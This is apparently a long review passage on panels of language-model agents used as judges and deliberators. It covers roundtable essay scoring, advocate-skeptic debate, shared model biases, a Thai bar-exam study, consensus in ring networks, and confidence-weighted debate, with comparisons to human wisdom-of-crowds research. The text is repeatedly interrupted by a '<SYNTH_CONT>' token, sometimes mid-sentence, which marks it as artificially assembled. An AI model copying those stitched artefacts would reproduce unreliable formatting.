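Reliability is how closely raters agree, and validity is how closely their ratings match a trusted standard. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa uses a similar scale to compare two sets of scores, and weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

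Suppose experts give three essays scores of 3, 5 and 7, and three models each give the same essays 5, 7 and 9. The models agree perfectly with each other, so their alpha is 1, but their quadratic weighted kappa with the experts is only 0.57. Deliberation makes agents' answers more alike, so it tends to raise reliability whether or not it brings their scores closer to the experts'.

The agents on a panel can each grade a different trait, such as grammar or structure, or they can all score the same thing, as the jurors in ProofAgent Harness do. Hu and colleagues tested debating judges mostly on tasks with answer keys, whereas essay grades can be checked only against other people's opinions.

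### A simulated round table

Roundtable Essay Scoring, which Jang, Moon and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM Agents at the Roundtable*, works as follows:

1. A model invents four evaluators suited to the assignment and the student's age, such as an eighth-grade English teacher.
2. Each evaluator writes its own rubric, with three traits to mark.
3. Each evaluator gives its reasons and then a score for each trait.
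4. A model receives all four evaluations and writes a discussion in which the evaluators defend and refine their views, followed by a moderator's final mark.

The model writes the whole discussion in a single response. This simulates deliberation, because no agent reads the others' marks and then separately revises its own.

Jang and colleagues tested the system on 1,298 essays from ASAP, a collection written by students in grades 7 to 10 for eight assignments. The table shows the average kappa with the human marks.

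| Method | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| One model marking each trait from a human-designed rubric | 0.412 | 0.304 |
| Four evaluators, no discussion | 0.439 | not tested |
| Four evaluators with discussion | 0.483 | 0.499 |

The 0.439 is calculated from the reported gain of 20.6% over the single prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, about 63% of the gain came before the discussion. Three of the eight assignments accounted for about four-fifths of what the discussion added, and one showed no gain. Increasing the number of rubric traits from four to twelve raised kappa by 22.9%, compared with 10% for the discussion.

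Even that 10% may not come from the discussion, because the last step also converts twelve trait scores into one mark on the human graders' scale, which runs from 0 to 3 for some assignments and from 0 to 60 for another. Jang and colleagues didn't test a moderator that read the four evaluations and gave a mark without writing a discussion, so their results don't show how much the conversion contributes.

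They used only three of the eight assignments to compare the full round-table system with methods that combine independent answers. Self-consistency, a majority vote among one model's answers, scored 0.203, 0.617 and 0.445, while the round table scored 0.229, 0.628 and 0.713. The large gap on the third assignment is hard to interpret because a single prompt also scored far above self-consistency there, at 0.672. The round table costs about five times as much as a single prompt, so the fairest comparison would be with the average of five single-prompt marks on all eight assignments.

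A published example shows how evaluators might share a mistake that discussion doesn't fix. For an essay about the effects of computers, three evaluators propose marks of 3, 3 and 5, and the moderator settles on 3. The sample rubric for this assignment runs from 1 to 6, but the human marks run from 2 to 12. If the moderator's 3 is on the rubric's scale, it corresponds to about 6 on the human scale. Both models agreed with the human graders less on this assignment than on any other, and a mix-up of scales may be one reason.

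### An advocate, a skeptic and a judge

*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses debate in the older sense, in which agents argue before a judge. For each trait of an essay, an advocate describes only its strengths, then a skeptic describes only its weaknesses. Neither gives or revises a score. A judge gives the score after reading both arguments, along with similar essays that people have already scored, one for each possible score where available.

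The researchers used two ASAP assignments, which asked for a story about patience and a true story involving laughter. They removed the debate and the marked examples separately, so this is a better test of debate than the round table's. The table gives the average kappa across traits, calculated from the published GPT-4o-mini results.

| What the judge has | Patience (4 traits) | Laughter (6 traits) |
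|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Rubric and debate | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Rubric and marked examples | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rubric, debate and marked examples | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Debate made no difference to the average on the patience essays and added 0.06 to 0.08 on the laughter essays. On the patience essays with marked examples, it raised kappa for organization from 0.47 to 0.64 but lowered it for ideas from 0.56 to 0.43. Each configuration ran only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Keramati and colleagues describe the rubric-only version both as one judge per trait and as several judges whose scores they averaged, so it is unclear which of these debate was compared with.

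The strongest evidence for debate comes from very good and very bad essays, which models tend to mark too close to the middle of the scale. On the patience essays, a judge with no examples came within a point of 42% of the extreme human marks without debate and 58% with it. When the judge had examples, debate raised the share from 75% to 80%.

A second round of arguments reduced agreement with the expert marks. Average kappa fell from 0.45 to 0.21 on the patience essays and from 0.57 to 0.42 on the laughter essays. When the skeptic led, it fell to 0.03 and 0.11. The judge's marks depended heavily on how the debate was arranged, which suggests that it was not weighing only the merits of the arguments.

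Keramati and colleagues also examined 173 marks that were more than a point from the human average even though the human graders nearly agreed with each other. The researchers attributed about half of these errors to the judge adopting the debate's framing or accepting an unfounded claim from it. This count leaves out any errors that debate prevented, so it doesn't show whether debate did more harm than good.

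With GPT-5, the system's kappa with the average of the human graders' marks for ideas was 0.75 on the patience essays, higher than the 0.69 between two human graders. But an average contains less random error than one person's mark, so it is easier to agree with.

### What averaging more models can't fix

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether a model is compared with one human rater or with the average of several. On one rubric, the correlation between a model and a single rater was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people. The model's correlation with the average of three people was 0.519, which would make it look better than a person.

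The main comparison uses 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the answers independently. Because the raters did not deliberate, the results describe the opinions models would bring to a discussion. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Rubric | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
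|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two rubrics, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but much less with people. Judging the models only by their agreement with each other would therefore overestimate their validity. The gap was smaller on task quality, where raters could check whether an answer met the requirements.

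Averaging more models removes their individual quirks but not their shared ones. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how close averages of one to five models came to the average of two people. They express closeness as an angle, whose cosine is the correlation shown here.

| Correlation with the average of two people | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
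| Five models averaged | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited models (estimates) | 0.40–0.45 | 0.43–0.47 | 0.64–0.68 |
| One other person | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited people (estimate) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The lower estimates for an unlimited number of models come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who assume that each added model yields about 0.6 times the improvement of the one before. They conclude that no number of these models would match one person on the subjective rubrics. But when errors are correlated, the formula for the variance of an average implies the improvements shrink more slowly. Fitting this formula to their results gives the higher estimates, which put a large panel slightly ahead of one person.

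A fairer comparison for an unlimited panel of models is an unlimited panel of people. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the average of many similar people would correlate with the average of two at √(2r/(1 + r)). The last row shows the results of this formula. On the subjective rubrics, many people would reach about 0.73, while many models would stay below 0.5. The models therefore rate quality in a shared way that differs from people's, and adding more models wouldn't remove the difference.

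The gap varied by language. The correlation between two models exceeded that between a model and a person by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. Task quality was the only checkable rubric, so the contrast between checkable and subjective judgements needs testing with other checkable rubrics.

Examples with human ratings helped on a separate set of medical advice, as they did in MADRAG. A 24-billion-parameter Indian model with such examples in its prompt reached a correlation of 0.184 with the human ratings, above GPT-5.5's 0.123. Both correlations are low, and this dataset has no measure of how well the human raters agreed with one another.

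### Three examiners and a missing citation

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Every rater had the question, the official grading regulation and a reference answer, but none saw the others' scores, so this study also tested independent ratings.

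Alpha was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the three examiners. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0.03 to 0.76, because the sample is small. Nearly all of the gap came from one question. On the five answers to that question, alpha was 0.68 for the models and −0.34 for the examiners, which means the examiners disagreed more than would be expected by chance. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

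Three of those five answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code. The regulation has no rule for this case. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable, while B and C treated it as good.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
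| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three models noticed the missing citation but disagreed about how much it should count. Averaged over these three answers, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the range that B and C used, and three scored between that range and A's scores. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, and only on two of the three answers. Across all 15 answers, its scores correlated only weakly with A's, so its strictness on those two may be chance.

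Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings consistent with the regulation, so the models' higher alpha doesn't mean they graded better. When the researchers replaced examiner A with Claude, the panel's alpha rose from 0.36 to 0.72 because the panel lost a legitimate reading.

### When the outlier is closest to the experts

Outlier revision could have the same effect without removing anyone. If the six raters in the table were one panel with a threshold of 3 points, their mean for the first answer would be 5.5 and the program would prompt only examiner A to revise. If A moved to 5.5, the mean would rise to 6.25 and no mark would reflect the strict reading. That reading might never come up in a discussion among models alone, because almost none of them start with it.

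When experts agree on a mark, a bias shared across the panel can make the outlier its most accurate rater. Suppose the panel's mean is b points above the experts' mark and one agent's mark is d points below that mean. The agent's mark is closer to the experts' than the panel's mean is whenever d is less than 2b.

For example, suppose experts give an essay 5, four models give it 8 and a fifth gives it 5.5. The panel's mean is 7.5, which is 2.5 points too high. The fifth model is 2 points below the mean but only half a point from the experts. If it revises its mark to 7.5, the mean rises to 7.9, even further from the experts' mark. But the range of marks shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.5, which makes the panel look more reliable.

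An agent that gave 10 would also be an outlier, and lowering its mark would help. A program can't identify which outlier is closer to the experts from the panel's marks alone. It also needs some expert-marked essays, which would show whether the panel tends to be too generous.

### When neighbours agree but the panel doesn't

The outlier-revision loop compares each agent with the whole panel. In a large panel, agents may see only some of the others' answers, and a designer might stop the loop once every agent agrees with the peers it sees. Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, show that the panel as a whole may still disagree at that point.

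Fifty agents were arranged in a ring, and each saw the previous estimates of a few neighbours on either side but not the reasons for them. In the main task, the agents estimated the time of day at which an event peaked. Their starting estimates went around the clock in the same order as their positions around the ring. In each round, they were prompted to give equal weight to their own last estimate and their neighbours'.

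In 90 trials, agreement between neighbours was almost equally strong throughout the panel. In 36 of these, the panel as a whole had no common answer, because the estimates spanned the whole clock even though each agent's estimate was close to its neighbours'.

If 50 agents' estimates are evenly spaced around a 24-hour ring, adjacent estimates are about 29 minutes apart. An agent that sees five neighbours on each side sees as many earlier estimates as later ones, so their average equals its own estimate. It has no reason to change its estimate, and a program that compared it with its neighbours' average would find no deviation. Agents on opposite sides of the ring would still differ by 12 hours.

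All 20 trials in which GPT-5-mini used more reasoning effort still ended in this pattern, because the agents followed the averaging instruction more exactly. The starting order favoured the pattern, but it also appeared in both higher-effort trials with shuffled starting estimates. When Hirota and colleagues rewired the ring at random, changing which peers each agent saw but not how many, the whole panel agreed in all 25 trials.

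GPT-5-mini agents also scored three short passages about a lighthouse from 1 to 100. They saw their neighbours' scores, again without reasons, and had no rubric. Rewiring the ring made the strength of local agreement more even across the panel. There were no expert scores to compare with, so the experiment can't show whether the final scores were better.

Scores lie on a line rather than a circle, so repeated averaging would eventually bring a connected panel to agreement, but this can take many rounds. If 50 agents are arranged in a ring and each gives half the weight to its own score and half to the average of its ten nearest neighbours, the DeGroot model predicts that a smooth variation in scores that rises and falls once around the ring keeps 88% of its size after three rounds and 27% after thirty. A program that stops when neighbours agree could report consensus while distant agents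 still give very different marks. The program can avoid this by checking the range of all 50 scores, even if each agent sees only ten.

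## Do groups of models deliberate as groups of people do?

The idea of outlier revision comes from research on people, whose estimates often improve after they hear from a group. Agents may respond differently. In one direct comparison, groups of agents agreed far more often than the people they stood in for, and their agreement did not reliably indicate that the answer was right.

### What research on people found

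Delphi groups are usually more accurate than groups that talk freely. Rowe and Wright's review counted five studies that found this and one that found the opposite. Compared with a plain average of independent answers, Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two. These counts don't show how large the differences were or which feature of Delphi produced them.

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, tested feedback in groups of people from the same political party, who might be expected to mislead one another. Republicans and Democrats answered factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as the unemployment rate under Barack Obama. Each person twice saw the average answer of four others from their party and could then revise their own. Both parties' mean estimates moved towards the truth. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues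 (2023), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, calculate that the groups' average error fell by 33% of the true value.

Averaging alone can't explain this, because the DeGroot model keeps the group's mean fixed when everyone has equal influence. The mean moved because people who started closer to the truth revised less, even allowing for how far they were from their neighbours. In the panel that answered 40, 42, 44, 46 and 88 when the truth was 40, the mean would fall from 52 to 49.1 if the first four moved 10% of the way to it and the last moved halfway. It would rise to 54.9 if the first four moved halfway and the last moved 10%.

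In *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues (2024) tried to spread people's estimates apart rather than rein in outliers. Before anyone gave an estimate, they had half of the crowd consider a very low number and the other half a very high one. These numbers, called anchors, pull people's estimates towards them. The average of all the estimates became more accurate in four experiments with 1,362 adults.

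The earlier paper *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas, 2023) models the effect with estimates of the height of the Eiffel Tower, taken as 324 metres. Without anchors, the crowd averages 250 metres. In the model, half the crowd sees an anchor of 10 metres and the other half sees 1,000 metres, and an anchor shifts estimates more the closer it is to the truth. With the paper's settings, the low-anchor half averages 109 metres and the high-anchor half averages 488. The table shows the squared errors if everyone gives the average answer of their half.

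| | Crowd's mean | Average squared error of individuals | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchors | 250 | 5,476 | 0 | 5,476 |
| Anchors of 10 and 1,000 | 298 | 36,449 | 35,797 | 652 |

Both findings fit the error identity, in which variance offsets individual error. Individual error fell by more than variance did in Becker's groups and rose by less than variance did in the anchored crowds, so group error fell in both cases.

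Extra variance makes the group more accurate only if the mean also moves towards the truth. If anchors push two halves of a group equally far apart around the old mean, the average squared error of individuals rises as much as the variance, and the group gains nothing. In one of the experiments, 396 Argentinians estimated percentages after considering either 5% or 95%. Without anchors, people guessed too high when the truth was below 50% and too low when it was above. Two equally strong anchors would have moved the average even closer to 50%, making it less accurate. The average improved because the anchor nearer the truth had a stronger effect.

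In both designs, what people already knew affected how far they followed an outside number. A revision procedure likewise needs agents that resist other answers more when their own are right. Hao and colleagues found the opposite among lone dissenters, who gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

Neither human result holds in every case. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data from 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* and found that the effect of social influence depends on how concentrated that influence is and how the first estimates are spread. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* tested a related technique, in which one person makes a second estimate from the perspective of someone who disagrees and averages the two, and found that it helped on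 difficult questions but not on easy ones.

Chuang and colleagues repeated Becker's experiment with agents playing Democrats and Republicans. With detailed personas, the group error of ChatGPT agents fell by 7.6% of the true value, compared with 33% for people. When the agents reasoned step by step, it fell by only 1.1%. Vicuna, an open model, showed no clear improvement. These are 2023 models, and a group that starts with more error can show a larger drop on this measure, so the gap may not be due only to how people and agents respond to feedback.

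### One hundred groups and four cards

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares people and agents on the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Players must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The right choice, which many people miss, is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

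Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed the task in a text chat and created one agent for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its participant had given before the discussion, because a model solving the puzzle itself would do much better than most people. In the main comparison, the agents ran on one DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length. As a check, Shao replayed the same groups with Qwen3-14B, an open model from another developer.

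How often the human groups reached consensus depends heavily on how consensus is scored. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and a silent member's earlier answer can keep an otherwise unanimous group from counting as a consensus. The agents almost always posted messages, and the program always required them to give a final answer.

| Which human answers count | Groups | Human consensus | Chat agents' lead | Reasoning agents' lead |
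|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last recorded choice | 100 | 24.0% | 62.0 points | 72.0 points |
| Only answers that people submitted | 98 | 52.0% | 34.0 points | 43.9 points |
| Only people who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% | 34.1 points | 44.4 points |

The top row shows the comparison Shao registered in advance. The two fairer comparisons were made after the results were known, which made it possible to choose a favourable analysis, but they produced smaller gaps than the registered one and gave nearly the same result. Roughly half of the human groups reached consensus, compared with 85% to 96% of the simulated ones.

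Agreement among the agents was a poor sign of accuracy. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same, to test whether the agents had simply recognised a famous puzzle.

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Share of agreeing groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (everyone's last choice) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 46% |
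| Chat agents, original puzzle | 54.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
| Reasoning agents, original puzzle | 84.0% | 12.0% | 88% |
| Chat agents, disguised puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% | 46% |
| Reasoning agents, disguised puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B agents, original puzzle | 23.7% | 42.0% | 36% |

The reasoning agents agreed in nearly every group on both versions, but the answers they agreed on were usually right for the undisguised version and usually wrong for the disguised one. The disguised rule is less natural and perhaps harder, yet it didn't lead to more disagreement.

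Some of this agreement arose without discussion. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, 31% of the chat groups ended in agreement, compared with 87% when the messages were visible. Discussion raised agreement on the right answer from 26% to 55% of groups, and on a wrong answer from 5% to 32%. The reasoning agents agreed in 91% of groups without seeing any messages, always on the right answer, because each dropped its assigned answer and solved the puzzle alone. When they could see messages, they agreed in every group, but on a wrong answer in 12% of them. Shao didn't run this control on the disguised puzzle, so the source of the wrong agreement there is unknown.

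The agents agreed too much to be good stand-ins for people, but they were better at the original puzzle. Accuracy improved during discussion in 61% of the chat groups and 85% of the reasoning groups, compared with 41% of the human groups. On questions of opinion, agents may instead agree too little. In five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the simulated students held on to their assigned opinions more than the real ones did, though with only 20 students this is very weak evidence.

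### People and models as judges of a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debate in its older sense, as a way to inform a judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of a question about a scientific or technological development, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever flown commercially. Judges chose a side before and after reading the debate.

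| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who instead questioned a single model arguing for one side did not improve, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered.

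The title is broader than these results. GPT-5.2 was also weaker than the debaters by benchmark scores, and it improved. People had much more room to improve, since about half of them had been selected for holding a false general belief about the topic. Even after the debate, people were right less often than every large commercial model. Among the judges, the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash improved, while older and smaller models mostly did not. Carro and colleagues tested no judge stronger than the debaters.

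They also gave models false or true beliefs through the prompt, to imitate people's preconceptions. Debate then raised GPT-4o's score by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but didn't help Claude Sonnet 4. They told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons, so a judge that kept its view may only have been following the first instruction.

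Some judges then discussed the debate in panels. Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A vote weighted by their confidence, with no discussion, was 65.3% accurate. Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges with prompted beliefs went from 51.1% to 50.0% when they could disagree at the end, and from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach consensus. Seven judges using different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

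The diverse panels became more accurate because judges in a correct minority were less likely to switch sides than judges in a wrong one. The table shows how often judges in the minority switched.

| Panel | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer | Wrong judges who switched to the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
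| 7 judges from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Becker's participants showed the same selective resistance, but among the models it appeared only in diverse panels. The difference between diverse and uniform panels is statistically clear only with seven judges. The diverse judges also had different demographic personas, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference.

### Who answers first

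A moral dilemma may have no right answer for a minority to defend. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, collected 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed these cases in pairs for up to four rounds, with instructions not to change a verdict merely to agree.

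When both models answered at the same time, their first verdicts matched on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas. After discussion, they still disagreed on only 9% to 17%. Some models changed their first verdict much more often than others. The table shows how often each did so, as a share of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Changes by the first model | Changes by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% |
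| GPT and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% |

GPT appears open to influence when the models answer in turn, although it looks almost immune when they answer simultaneously. When Claude went first and GPT could read its verdict before answering, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of dilemmas, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. When GPT went first, they agreed on only about 40%, so reading GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to differ.

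In a regression across all the experiments, GPT's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had already given that verdict. Each other model that had given a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of choosing it by 8.7, Gemini's by 5.2 and Claude's by 1.05. GPT rarely changed its verdict, but it readily adopted one it read before giving its own, so a test that measures only revisions would miss most of its conformity. Collecting first answers independently, as Delphi does, protects against this influence.

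When the prompt gave more weight to consensus, GPT changed its verdict five times as often against Claude, but the share of dilemmas ending in agreement rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%. Sometimes two models answering simultaneously swapped verdicts and so still disagreed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and describe the models as outdated, so the contrast between formats is more likely to last than the figures for particular models.

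### What gets lost on the way to agreement

A panel can also reach agreement by dropping the facts that made a question difficult. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this on 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 questions drawn from news articles. They split each background into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial yes or no position. After every round, a model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' responses.

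| Model, with every agent hearing all the others | Critical facts left after three rounds, moral dilemmas | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

A fact counts as lost when no agent's latest response contains it. Across all models and communication patterns, panels lost between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts. Some loss is natural, since people also leave things out when they summarise a discussion, and an agent may rely on a fact without repeating it. In a control without interaction, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts on the news questions over three rounds, compared with 67.8% in discussion, so most of the loss came with the exchange.

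Agents tended to keep general statements and drop specific ones. GPT-5, acting as evaluator, judged that the facts remaining anywhere in the panel gave a misleading picture of 31% of the moral dilemmas after one round of deliberation and 65% after three.

The agents' positions converged at the same time. Wan and colleagues measure this with stance entropy, which is −Σ p · log p, where p is the share of agents holding each position. An even split scores 0.69, a 9–1 split 0.33 and unanimity 0. The score fell from round to round and ended well below that of real discussions on social media. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. With two possible answers, chance alone could produce a match about half the time, so the model's own leaning explains only part of the convergence.

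A panel of models can keep its disagreements and still lose the facts behind them. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the panel kept more of its disagreement but hardly any more of its facts. Mixing models probably added little, since a panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts on news questions, close to the 56% average for panels that used only one of the three models.

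It is less certain that losing facts makes judgments worse. Wan and colleagues tested panels on uncontroversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with the full background, and the panels got 19.2% of them wrong. But the panels couldn't have done better than the single model, because only cases it got right were chosen. Without a second attempt by the single model, nobody can tell how many of the panels' errors came from discussion.

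### What accuracy means when people disagree

For contested questions, researchers can compare a panel with the range of human opinion instead of an answer key. Suppose 60% of people think someone who posted about a dispute did nothing wrong and 40% think the poster was at fault. A panel of five can match that split with a 3–2 vote, but three plausible scores rank the possible results differently. The distance below is half the sum of the absolute differences between the panel's shares and the human shares.

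| Panel's verdicts (not at fault – at fault) | Matches the commonest human view | Distance from the human split | Chance that a random agent and a random person agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Yes | 40 points | 60% |
| 3–2 | Yes | 0 points | 52% |
| 0–5 | No | 60 points | 40% |

Discussion that turns a 3–2 split among agents into a 5–0 vote does no harm if the aim is to match the most common view, and it even helps if the aim is to agree with individual people as often as possible. But if each agent is supposed to represent part of the public, the 5–0 vote leaves out the views of 40% of the public.

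The problem comes from asking agents for their own verdicts. If the panel instead estimates what share of people would blame the author, 40% is the right answer, and all five agents can agree on it without hiding that people disagree. That estimate has a measurable error, which outlier revision can reduce or increase in the same ways as for any other estimate.

Whether a panel of models meets this standard depends on which people it is compared with, and Reddit commenters are not a representative sample of the public. People may also change their minds after a discussion, so a panel could match their first opinions but not their considered ones. On questions with a right answer, matching people can mean copying their mistakes. A faithful simulation of the Wason groups would often get the puzzle wrong, which would make it a poor problem-solver.

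Models can also match people's individual opinions without matching how groups of people deliberate. Shao's agents began with the participants' own answers, and so with the same spread of opinion, but they reached consensus far more often than the human groups did. Someone using such a panel to predict a jury or a citizens' assembly would need to check it against how often real groups still disagree at the end, as well as what their members think at the start.

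## Which changes to the procedure protect a correct minority?

In plain debate, an agent that is right but outnumbered has little protection. Every answer counts equally, even if some agents are unsure or agree too easily, and nothing outside the group's opinion can settle a dispute. Five recent studies changed one or more of these conditions, and each reported higher accuracy than its baseline of plain debate or voting. None tested outlier revision, so applying their remedies to it takes some inference.

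### Weighting answers by confidence

In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, debate leaves average accuracy unchanged, because a right answer and a wrong one each add 1 to an option's weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep this model but have each agent state a confidence between 0 and 1, which its peers add instead of 1. An agent's new probability of choosing the right option is then

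p_new = λ · p + (1 − λ) · q.

Here p is the old probability, q is the right option's share of all the confidence the agents expressed, and λ is the agent's old total weight divided by its new one. If agents express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, q is higher than p on average, and expected accuracy rises with each round.

Confidence weighting protects a correct minority only when the minority is more confident than the majority. Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right option and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If they give right answers with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, they will be right 65.5% of the time after one exchange. If the two confidence levels are reversed, accuracy falls to 54.3%.

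Untrained models don't meet this condition reliably. On hard questions, Qwen2.5-7B was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one in about 58% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models with rewards for answering correctly and for stating a confidence that matched their accuracy. This raised the figure to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B. After training, stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by 15 to 17 percentage points on average.

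Their other change was to draw ten first answers and start the debate from the set of five with the most distinct answers. With Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0%. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
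| Plain debate, five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from a diverse start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse start, training without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Confidence training, ordinary start | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Confidence training and diverse start | 76.0% | 70.8% |

With both changes, debate beat the vote by about two points. The confidence reward added two points for Qwen and one for Llama over the same training without it. The vote used five answers, while the debate used 25 responses and five spare first answers, so a vote over more answers might close the gap.

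As a side effect, the training also led agents to stop discussing one another's reasoning and give only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". After such training, these phrases in a transcript are no evidence that an agent weighed a peer's argument.

A diverse start can turn a correct majority into a minority. If ten answers include six right ones and four different wrong ones, the most diverse set of five contains all four wrong answers and only one right one. This may be why the diverse start alone scored about two points below the vote on MMLU with both models. For numerical questions, choosing the most scattered estimates could similarly distort the median.

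### Consulting others only when unsure

In the design by Yoa and colleagues, a leading agent consults others only if it seems unsure, either because a word in its final answer had too low a probability or because the model spread its probability over too many alternatives. A "devil's advocate" then attacks the solution, and the leader answers again. If the leader is still unsure, a second agent gives hints, and after that a third, acting as an expert, explains what the reasoning is missing.

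None of these critics may state an answer. The leader therefore receives objections but no count of the agents that disagree with it, which removes the pressure to agree with a majority. The table compares this method with a vote among seven answers and a two-round debate among three agents.

| Questions and model | One agent | Vote | Debate | Selective consultation | Tokens per question, vote | Tokens, selective consultation |
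|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% | 86.4% | 74.8% | 87.2% | 5,200 | 1,100 |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 7,300 | 1,800 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3-8B | 25.7% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 32.9% | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8% | 84.7% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 11,700 | 2,600 |

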